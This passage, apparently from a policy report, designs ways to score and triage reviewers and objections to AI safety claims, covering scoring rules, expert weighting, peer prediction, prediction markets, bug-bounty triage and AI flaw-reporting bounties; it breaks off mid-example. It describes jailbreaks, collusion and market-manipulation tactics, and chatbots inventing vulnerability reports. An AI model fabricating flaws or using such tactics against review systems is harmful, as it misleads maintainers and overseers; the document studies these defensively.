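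Nobody can check an answer like "strong support" against an outcome. For statements that someone will settle, the rating form also needs to ask how likely the statement is to prove true. The form's existing confidence question asks whether an audit would leave the reviewer's answer within one step. Scoring that question would push everyone towards the middle of the five-step scale, because a middle answer is within one step of three answers, including itself, and an answer at either end is within one step of only two.

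The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a claim proves false, a reviewer who gave it 0.8 loses 0.8² = 0.64, and one who gave it 0.2 loses 0.2² = 0.04. A reviewer who gives 0.5 loses 0.25 whether the claim is true or false.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if experts get their best expected score by stating their true belief, and only by doing so. The Brier score passes this test. If a reviewer believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, her expected loss is

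p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, so her best report is *q* = *p*. A rule that penalized the absolute gap between report and outcome, rather than its square, would reward exaggeration. If she believed the probability was 0.7, her average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

The reviewer with the best score under a proper scoring rule may not have the most realistic probabilities. In Nane and Cooke's example, two forecasters each sort 1,000 days into ten groups, with chances of rain from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, rain falls exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in every group with a forecast below 50%, and on 99% of the days in every group above 50%. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly off but earn a better Brier score, about 0.09 against 0.17, where lower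 is better. (Nane and Cooke use a version of the score that is twice as large.) They treat this as a flaw, but it seems a small one for a safety operator, which would want a reviewer who almost always tells sound claims from unsound ones and could correct the percentages later.

Differences in question difficulty are a bigger problem. A reviewer who gives 0.95 to ten easy statements, all true, loses 0.0025 on each. One who gives 0.7 to ten hard statements, of which seven are true, loses 0.21 on average, although her probabilities were exactly right. Nane and Cooke looked at where the true answers fell within the ranges given by 20 experts in a study of ice sheets. The question explained 55% of the variation in position, and the expert explained less than 2%.

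The operator should therefore subtract from each reviewer's loss the average loss of the other reviewers who rated the same statement. This keeps the rule proper, because a reviewer's own report doesn't affect the others' losses. But a reviewer competing with her panel has a reason to withhold a good objection, so the operator should score only first-round ratings, which are final before anyone reads the objections.

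Even a fair score can't reliably rank reviewers until many statements have been settled. Suppose one reviewer's forecasts of 0.8 come true 80% of the time and another's forecasts of 0.7 come true 70% of the time. After ten settled statements each, the better reviewer has the better score only 71% of the time, compared with about 95% after 100.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-tested method for weighting experts by past performance. Before answering the real questions, experts answer seed questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. A seed question for a safety panel might be "What percentage will this model score when an outside team reruns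 its virology test?"

The calibration score measures how well the answers fit those percentages. With *N* questions, *s* for the share of true values that fell in each interval and *p* for the share that should have, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals

and converts it into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are two invented experts with ten questions each.

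| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges were too narrow, and six of the ten true values fell outside them. An expert could avoid this by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which rises as ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. Even if B were twice as informative as A, A would get roughly 190 times B's weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.

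Most tests favour the classical model over equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that luck couldn't explain how much the real experts differed.

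Professional standing is a poor substitute for such a test. Cooke wrote in Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, and the medical journals similarly found that academic rank didn't predict better reviews. In another article, Colson and Cooke reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Cooke co-wrote all of these tests, and other researchers are less convinced. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights reward honest answers and whether they work on new questions. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance, and that a later analysis of 40 studies by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference. They reply that both analyses were biased against performance weights because they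 left out one question at a time. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite three studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early tests also set and judged the weights with the same formula and the same questions. Later tests used fresh questions but kept the formula. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi did use a simpler measure, the distance between the combined middle estimate and the truth. Compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates, combining their full ranges with equal weights cut the typical error by a factor of 1.46, and performance weights raised that to 1.65. So most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges, and weighting them by performance reduced the remaining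 error by only about 12%.

The model also tends to give one or two people nearly all the weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes a study of political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001 and one of them got 98% of the weight. Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts, half of them badly calibrated, with 20 independent seed questions. On new questions, the standard weights reduced error by 5% compared with equal weights, and the same weights without a cut-off reduced it by 17%. When most of the experts were well calibrated, the standard weights did slightly worse than equal weights, but dropping the cut-off still gave a 16% improvement. A safety operator should leave out the cut-off, since a single dominant reviewer would also be the obvious target for bribery.

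Calleo's main criticism is that the model treats seed questions as independent when they often aren't. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depends on how one models the correlations between questions. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones. Ten seed questions from one system card would have this problem, because one surprise about the AI model could make every reviewer wrong on all ten. The operator should draw seed questions from several developers and kinds of test.

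*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's performance weights helped most when the group included unreliable ones. This suggests that performance weights will help less if the issuer's work samples keep out weak reviewers.

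### Claims that never resolve

Track-record scoring and prediction markets both need observable outcomes, which many safety claims don't have. An outside team can rerun a test within weeks, or check whether DeepMind's four-month expiry date held. But nobody can observe that a model "could not cause severe harm". If it causes none, it may have been safe, or harm may have been avoided by chance.

Rare harms also make overconfident reviewers look good. Suppose ten claims each have a 10% chance of ending in a serious incident. One reviewer correctly says 10% every time and another says 1%. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten ends in an incident, in which case the overconfident reviewer gets the better Brier score.

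Waiting for claims to fail causes the opposite error. Suppose eight of ten claims are true but nobody ever confirms them, while the two false ones end in public incidents. A reviewer who gave every claim a 0.2 chance of being true has a recorded loss of 0.04 per claim, and one who gave every claim 0.8 has a loss of 0.64. If all ten had resolved, the pessimist's average loss would have been 0.52 and the optimist's 0.16. To avoid this bias, the operator should randomly choose which claims get a full audit before anyone rates them.

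| Substitute for an outcome | What it can score | When the answer arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with planted errors | How closely a reviewer reads | At once | Reviewers may recognise or share the fakes |
| Reruns and deep audits | Test results and whether the tests were valid | Weeks to months | Expensive, and auditors make mistakes |
| Incidents | Claims about harm and safeguards | Years later, or never | No incident is weak evidence of safety |
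| Peer prediction | Any statement | At once | Rewards agreement, even on a wrong answer |

Planted errors are the most practical place to start. The operator would write a short safety claim about an invented model, include a kind of mistake found in real claims, and mix it in with the statements a reviewer gets. A good example from METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey is a staff survey that counts a missing answer as a "no". About half of these test claims should be sound. If 80% had errors, a reviewer could give every one a 20% chance of being true and lose only 0.16 on average without reading any.

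The operator would need to plant errors often. Suppose careful reading takes eight extra hours, worth $800, and raises the chance of catching a planted error from 10% to 60%. With a $2,000 bonus for catching it, careful reading earns an extra $1,000 on average when there is an error to find. At least 80% of review packages would need a planted error for the expected bonus to cover the reviewer's extra time. Many reviewers would read carefully anyway, out of pride or curiosity, so the share needed in practice is probably lower.

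The operator can only plant errors it has already thought of, and a reviewer who excels at catching missing survey answers may not know how a model behaves in real use. Reviewers may also use a chatbot to find the planted errors, in which case the score measures the chatbot's ability instead of theirs. Scores on test claims should therefore set a reviewer's starting weight, and results from reruns and audits should gradually replace them. Incidents can adjust the record years later.

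### Peer prediction and why colluders can beat it

Peer prediction scores reviewers by comparing their reports with one another when nobody knows the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains the idea using academic peer review. A good paper should get many positive reports, and a bad paper should get more negative ones, so a reviewer's honest opinion helps predict what the others will report. The simplest version pays two reviewers when they agree.

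Suppose two reviewers independently judge claims, each correctly 70% of the time, and each gets $100 when they agree. If both are honest, they agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so each earns $58 per claim on average. If both always say "sound" without reading the claims, each earns $100 per claim.

Newer versions subtract the agreement expected by chance. If half the claims are sound, two honest reviewers who agree on the same claim 58% of the time would still agree half the time on unrelated claims, so they score 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. Two who always say "sound" would agree on everything, related or not, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. But two reviewers can still outscore the honest pair by coordinating on an easily observed signal, such as which developer made the claim. If half the claims come from OpenAI and both reviewers mark down exactly those, they agree on every claim but only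 half the time across unrelated ones. They score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, about six times as much as the honest pair.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is general. Suppose people can all see an easy signal as well as the one the operator wants, which takes more effort to observe. Then no mechanism that relies on their reports alone, without knowledge of how their information is distributed, can guarantee that honest work earns everyone the most. Their example is students who grade essays by length. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that in a large class of mechanisms, honesty never earns strictly more than agreeing to swap the labels. If everyone calls unsound claims "sound" and sound claims "unsound", they agree with each other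 just as often as if they had all been honest.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each reviewer for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose three of seven reviewers call a claim unsound when the average prediction was 10%. Each of the three scores ln(0.43/0.10) = 1.46 for that answer, and the other four each score ln(0.57/0.90) = −0.45. This is appealing for safety claims because it can reward a reviewer for reporting an obscure flaw even when they expect few others to have noticed it. But the three would get the same score if they had agreed on their answer beforehand.

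The truth serum's guarantee also requires an infinite number of participants, according to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016). Later versions work with small groups, but Gao and colleagues' result applies to those that rely only on reports. They describe the experimental evidence as mixed, since participants reported honestly in some studies but colluded on uninformative answers in another. Xing and Brian describe conference reviewers recruiting strangers online, so safety reviewers wouldn't need to know each other to collude.

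Peer prediction has done better with AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scored language models' answers by how much they helped a small, weak model predict other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was trained to deceive. The paper also proves that if participants start with the same beliefs, nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest, and no other stable pattern of answers gives anyone a higher score. But the proof assumes that each report depends only on the participant's own answer to the question, so it doesn't cover pairs who coordinate on something else, such as which company made the claim.

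An operator with access to some trusted answers doesn't need peer prediction. Gao and colleagues compared it with checking some reports against a trusted evaluator, rewarding agreement, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. This simpler method needed fewer trusted evaluations than any comparable peer-prediction scheme they knew of. A similar system worked well for three years in a large university class where students graded each other. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) provides a scale for comparing the two approaches, where 1 is equivalent to checking every task and 0 to paying people at random. Safety panels should use peer prediction at most to flag reviews for a second look, and never to set a reviewer's weight.

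### Carrying a score between unlinked reviews

A reviewer needs a way to use her score once she has one. If she has a lasting pseudonym or a code number at the registrar, the operator can keep a tally for her, as bug-bounty platforms do for people who report flaws. If she uses a fresh identity for every review, she has to bring her score to each new review herself, without letting anyone connect her reviews.

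An exact score would give her away, since few people have a score of 0.1734. *Sandi* (2024), a design for holding message senders accountable, shows recipients only a broad band such as "medium" or "high". Its central server still knows everyone's exact score. A review system could hide the score from the operator too, by combining the anonymous credentials described earlier with single-use serial numbers:

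1. When the reviewer joins, the issuer signs a credential that contains a secret number, a neutral starting score and a serial number. The issuer can't see the secret or the serial number.
2. When she submits a review, her software reveals the serial number, which the operator marks as used, and proves that her score is in, say, the upper band. The operator signs a replacement without seeing its contents. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the replacement has the same score, a new serial number and a note of the open review.
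3. When the statement is settled, the operator publishes the loss on each review. Her software proves that it has added the loss for the review in the note, without revealing which review that was, and she gets another replacement.

*Reputation Systems for Supply Chains* (2023) cites more than a dozen designs for private reputation systems, including one that builds reputation into anonymous credentials, so the operator wouldn't have to invent the cryptography.

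A reviewer who gave a false claim a probability of 0.8 has a reason not to collect her loss of 0.64. But because of the note in her credential, a loss she hasn't collected by a deadline counts as 1, the worst possible score. If she tries to use an old copy of her credential from before the bad review, the operator will recognise the used serial number and reject it. She can't start again under a new name either, because the registrar gives each person only one credential. She can leave the pool for good, but then her ratings no longer influence anything.

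The bands can't be very precise. With 100 reviewers in each field, as in the earlier example, and at least 50 people in every band, there is room for only two bands, so the operator could give fully anonymous reviewers only two different weights, however much their accuracy varied. These reviewers should also all update their credentials in the same week, because someone who updated an hour after a statement's result came out would probably have rated that statement. *Sandi* similarly updates scores only at the end of fixed periods.

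### Markets on scientific claims

A prediction market lets people trade shares that pay, for example, $1 if a statement proves true. If a share costs 70 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 70%. Anyone with better information can profit by trading, which moves the price towards their own estimate. An operator could use this to learn from experts it didn't recruit.

The closest precedents are markets on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. In a 2015 study by Anna Dreber and colleagues, psychologists traded on the outcomes of such replications. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market was right about 71% of 41 findings, compared with 58% for a survey taken beforehand. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues reported replications of 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Traders expected about 63%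 to succeed, and 62% did.

The markets' advantage over surveys shrank with more data. Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects in 2021, covering 103 findings, and the markets picked the right outcome 73% of the time. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, and average survey answers at 0.56. An operator that already collects reviewers' probabilities would therefore gain little from adding a market. In these projects, a fixed test also settled each market soon afterwards and no trader controlled the result, conditions that safety claims mostly lack.

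*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes paying traders according to another participant's forecast when nobody will ever know the outcome. Such a market is a form of peer prediction and shares its vulnerability to collusion.

### What it costs to move a price

A developer might buy shares in its own claim to make the model look safer. In theory, this attracts traders who profit by pushing the price back. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a 2006 laboratory experiment in which they paid some traders extra for a high price. The other traders allowed for this, and prices stayed as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

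Real markets have proved easier to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets on 817 markets, many of them about AI, on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five, or left alone. The ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

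Markets with few traders were the easiest to move. Within a week, traders undid 33% of the change in markets with an above-average number of traders, but only 17% in the others. Traders also apparently corrected the price more when they had another estimate to compare it with. They undid 47% of the change when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% when it didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a much larger change might have looked implausible and faded faster.

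Manifold's pricing rule shows how cheaply a developer can move a market's price. An automated trader holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. Suppose it holds 100 of each, so the price is 50%, and a developer spends $100 on "yes". The automated trader turns the money into 100 new shares of each kind, then gives the developer enough "yes" shares to bring the product of its two stocks back to 10,000. That leaves it with 200 "no" and 50 "yes" shares, so the price is now 200/250, or 80%. The developer has raised the apparent chance that its model is safe by 30 points. If the stock were 100 times larger, the same rise would cost $10,000, which is still far less than the $66,000 estimate for bribing three reviewers.

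Someone who still thinks the probability is 50% could buy "no" shares at 20 cents and expect a profit, but only if the claim gets settled. If that takes three years, or never happens, few people will tie up their money to correct the price.

High trading volume is some reassurance only if it is genuine. In wash trading, people under common control trade with each other to make a market look busy. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) cites an estimate that this accounted for 70% of cryptocurrency trading volume, and *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found strong evidence of it in 282 meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. These are not prediction markets, but a developer could do the same in one to make a price it had rigged look well tested. Market operators should therefore measure activity by the number of verified traders instead of the dollars traded.

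### When developer staff know the answer

Insider trading is already a problem on the big prediction markets, where people trade tens of billions of dollars a month, according to Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that US authorities charged a Google employee who had won more than $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly by using company data. Small bets can be suspicious too. In October, the exchange Kalshi was examining a handful that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026). None of these bets was about the safety of an AI model, but they show that employees, including those at a company that develops AI, will trade on what they know.

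Insider trades can make prices more accurate. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, argues that these trades are giving away military plans, which is possible only if the trades carry true information. An engineer who knows that a safeguard doesn't work could likewise warn the public by betting against it. But she would risk her job and perhaps prosecution, and it would be safer to send the operator an objection that others can check.

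The same market would also attract people who want to mislead. As an invented example, suppose someone makes a big "yes" purchase on 30% of true claims, because staff have good news or the company wants a higher price, and on 15% of false ones, only to raise the price. A reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that estimate to 67% after seeing such a purchase (0.30 / 0.45), but the market price may imply 80%. Outsiders who suspect insider trading will stay away, since whoever sells to them probably knows more, and with fewer traders the price becomes even easier to move.

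Staff can also influence the outcomes they bet on. For example, a safety engineer who had bet that a safeguard would fail would have a reason to leave it broken. Chakraborty and Das (2014) study markets with this problem in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*.

A thin public market on a broad safety claim would therefore probably mislead more than it informed. A market is easier to justify for narrow questions that an outside party will soon settle, such as whether a rerun within 90 days will come within three points of the published score. Even then, the operator should bar the developer's staff from trading, publish the number of traders next to the price, and keep the price out of the combined rating.

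### Unpaid forecasting tournaments

A tournament can collect forecasts on the same narrow questions without letting anyone buy influence. Each participant states a probability, and the organiser grades it with a proper scoring rule once the answer is known. If one of 20 forecasters raises a forecast from 50% to 100%, the average moves by 2.5 percentage points, however much money that person has.

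The best-known example of choosing forecasters by their track record is a five-year contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The winner, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 ordinary people by their scores. Colson and Cooke see this as strong support for weighting experts by past performance, but note that the questions concerned current events, not technical uncertainties. Money doesn't seem essential to accuracy. The prediction market platform Manifold rewards most users with little more than status and donations to charity, and Rasooly and Rozzi found its markets about as accurate as those on more traditional platforms.

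A tournament still needs questions whose answers will become known, and unpaid experts may put little work into their forecasts. Prizes can also weaken the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule creates. If only first place brings recognition, a forecaster who believes 70% may have a better chance of winning by saying 100%, because careful forecasts rarely finish first among hundreds of entrants. A safety operator could avoid this by publishing broad score bands instead of a ranking, which the reviewers' anonymity requires anyway. It could also open the tournament to people outside the reviewer pool and invite those in the top band to take the work sample.

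## Sorting objections and checking the evidence behind them

People who can't rate a safety claim can still send the operator objections to it. But if anyone can object, the operator has to find the good objections among the bad ones. Software projects have the same problem with bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws. They call the first sorting of these reports triage.

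### Triage step by step

HackerOne hosts bug bounties for many organisations. Its documentation shows how triage usually works, as do the public records of curl, free software for transferring data over the internet.

1. **Completeness.** A report must let someone else find the flaw. Salesforce's *Achieve success with your vulnerability report* asks for the affected product, the steps to reproduce the flaw and its effect on the business, among other things. If a reporter doesn't supply missing details within 30 days, the report closes without a penalty, according to HackerOne's *Report States*.
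2. **Scope.** The triager checks that the programme covers this kind of flaw.
3. **Duplicates.** The triager looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and links the new one to the original.
4. **Reproduction.** Someone follows the reporter's steps to see if the flaw appears.
5. **Severity.** curl has four levels, from low to critical. Reporters normally rate their findings several degrees worse than curl's security team does.
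6. **Reply.** HackerOne tells companies to explain why they rejected a report. At curl, someone typically answered within an hour, and the team took about 36 hours to decide that a problem was a security flaw.
7. **Appeal.** In February 2026 a reporter asked MITRE, which settles disputes about official vulnerability listings, to overrule curl's decision not to list a bug. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and sided with curl in June, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026).

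Triagers can usually dismiss the worst reports within minutes. Long, well-written reports that turn out to be wrong cost them far more time.

### What HackerOne's points reward

A new HackerOne account starts with 100 points and can't fall below zero. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists what each outcome adds or takes away.

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report, sent before the company fixed or published the flaw | +2 |
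| Informative: true, but needs no action | 0 |
| Not applicable: no valid problem that others can reproduce | −5 |
| Duplicate of a fixed flaw that was already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the company's average payment. People with many points get invitations to private bounties, and those whose points drop are allowed to send fewer reports.

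Point totals can reward quantity, so HackerOne also calculates an average per report, called Signal, which excludes duplicates and informative reports. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives an example in which Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09. The software project Node.js requires a Signal of at least 1.0, although newcomers can send a few reports and people below the threshold can contact the team another way. If none of a person's reports are spam, reaching 1.0 means that at least half of the reports that count were valid.

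The points discourage people from reporting anything they are unsure of. Leaving bounties aside, if a report will be judged either valid or not applicable, the reporter gains points on average only when the chance of it being valid is above 42% (5/12). Someone with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.4 points on average. A busy security team may be glad to miss such reports, but a 30% chance that a safeguard against biological weapons doesn't work is worth investigating. An operator should therefore deduct nothing for an honest objection that fails, and penalize only invented evidence and repeated spam.

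Penalties do little to deter people with no reputation to protect. Stenberg points out that new users can open another account the following week. An operator that accepts objections from people without credentials will have the same problem, so it should check credential holders' objections first and limit how many each person can have open. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time.

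### What AI-written reports did to curl

curl started its bounty in April 2019. Most of the figures below come from Stenberg's posts, including *curl bug-bounty stats*. The confirmed rate for spring 2026 comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of his posts. These rates describe one heavily tested project and may not be typical.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities |
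|---|---|---|---|
| First five and a half years | About 6 a month | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 2025 | About 2 a week by July | About 5% or less | No figure |
| 2026, before the November scan | More than one a day by May | 15–16% in spring | About 43% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

By July 2025, about a fifth of that year's submissions to curl were "AI slop", reports of flaws that a chatbot had typically invented. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At that rate, the eight that arrived in one week took between 12 and 96 hours of work from a team of seven, most of whom didn't work on curl full time.

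curl stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, after the bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. Stenberg thought that money explained much of the flood, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the bounties for Ruby, Node and Rails also paid and had no meaningful increase in reports. He decided against charging people to submit reports, partly because a fee would put off some who had found real flaws.

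The project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, where, among other problems, it could not publish invalid reports. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards, and around then the quality of reports rose sharply. When asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, said it had changed nothing and that "the tooling changed". In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

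The curl team then received more good reports than it could handle. In July, it refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with support contracts. In October, it was getting about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that since October 26 the team has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help, and has kept only the more serious ones private.

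Banning AI-written reports would have been a mistake. In September an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. In November the scanner sent curl 45 more reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five described real vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs, three described things that weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but most of those problems were much less serious than reported.

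An operator should expect objections to be polished, often factually right, and exaggerated. Producing them will cost much less than checking them. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of an engineer's time on each finding came to $128,000.

### How ICLR handled AI-written reviews

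No test program can prove that a review of a research paper is right, so the ICLR 2026 conference relied on human judgement. According to its retrospective, the conference ran two AI-text detectors on 76,139 reviews. If both flagged a review as entirely AI-written, the conference told the official in charge of the paper, who considered this along with other signs of poor quality. The conference removed reviewers only if officials repeatedly flagged their work as poor.

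Requiring two detectors to flag the same review reduces false accusations. Suppose people had written all the reviews and each detector wrongly flagged 2% of them. One detector would flag about 1,500 reviews, but if the two made errors independently, both would flag only about 30 of the same reviews. Real detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true number would be higher.

ICLR was stricter about papers that cited nonexistent sources. Software flagged suspicious references, and at least three people looked at each flagged paper because the software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fakes but let authors appeal. An operator can likewise reject objections that rely on invented sources without rejecting those that merely sound like a chatbot wrote them.

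### Where people can report AI flaws now

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and Appel proposed a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers and bounties that cover more than security. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company and publish it after a delay.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the number of required fields ranged from four to 20. Most asked for the model's name but not for details that developers need, such as whether the person reporting had used the model through a website or another company's product.

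Their own tool, FLARE-AI, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (the tool directs these cases to the authorities). It then shows only relevant questions, six of them compulsory. Reporters can download the finished report without identifying themselves, or send it to several organisations at once. At its July launch, the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Nobody has measured whether the tool speeds up triage.

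AI developers pay for reports of some safety flaws, but on narrow terms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many different questions. The table draws on *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) and *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

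| Bounty | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws | Up to $172,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Public; a hijack must work at least half the time; no jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000; private; applicants give their name and affiliation and sign a nondisclosure agreement |
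| Anthropic, safety (from May 2025) | Weaknesses in the filters on Claude Opus 4 | Invitation only |

None of these bounties offers money for showing that a safety claim doesn't follow from its evidence, so the operator needs its own channel. The 50% rule would also be too strict for objections, because if a safeguard fails once in 100 attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Longpre and Appel's form is better suited to safety claims because reporters use it to state how often the bad output appears.

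### Adapting triage to safety claims

An objector should name the statement they dispute, explain the fault in a few sentences of their own, and say how someone else could check it. The triager should merge duplicates without counting them as votes, since ten people may have got the same objection from the same chatbot. The triager should also decide how severe each objection is, because objectors will exaggerate, and should base this on how much the statement's rating would change if the objection were right.

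Who settles an objection depends on what it disputes.

| Objection | Example | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Two tables in a system card give different totals | The triager, from the documents |
| Test | A safeguard fails more often than the developer reported | Someone who can rerun the test |
| Reasoning | Ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up | Nobody for certain; reviewers weigh it in their second round |

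If a test needs private access, the operator should ask an evaluator that already has it, such as METR or a government institute, to run it. The operator should decide in advance what question the test will answer and what result would settle it, pay for the test from the common pool, and withhold the objector's identity. If the developer refuses access, the operator should publish the refusal. If the objection includes a working jailbreak for weapons information, the operator should keep the method private and publish only the result.

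The developer needs a chance to correct errors, but it shouldn't be able to block publication. Anthropic (2026) used to tell people who reported security flaws that it supported their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. But in the same clause, it also told them to wait for its written notice and set no deadline for giving it, which could have let it block publication. The operator should give the developer ten working days to reply, then publish the objection whether or not the developer has replied. If the developer documents a factual error, the triager corrects it and keeps the original visible. If the developer disputes the reasoning, its reply appears next to the objection. A reply that relies on private evidence should carry the label "not checked" until an evaluator has seen that evidence.

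The operator should also publish unproved objections, labeled "untested", if they are complete, in scope and possible to check. Anthropic's old policy required a working demonstration and let the company close theoretical AI-written reports, which makes sense for software but would exclude every objection about reasoning. The operator should withhold accusations of lying until they are proved, since an "untested" label wouldn't undo the damage to someone's reputation. It should hide all objections until the panel has submitted its first ratings, so that the objections don't influence those ratings. It should display the number of objections confirmed, not the number received, because a competitor could otherwise make a sound claim look bad by filing 200 weak objections.

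### One objection from arrival to publication

In this invented case, a developer states that its model refuses at least 99% of 2,000 secret prompts about biological weapons. The system card reports 1,986 refusals, or 99.3%. The panel has already submitted its first ratings.

1. **Day 1:** An anonymous objector sends four pages, mostly written by a chatbot, with the title "Critical failure". The triager asks for a short summary.
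2. **Day 2:** The summary says that 60 of the refusals were empty answers, which an appendix lists as time-outs. The objection is complete and in scope, and nobody else has raised it. The triager sends it to the developer.
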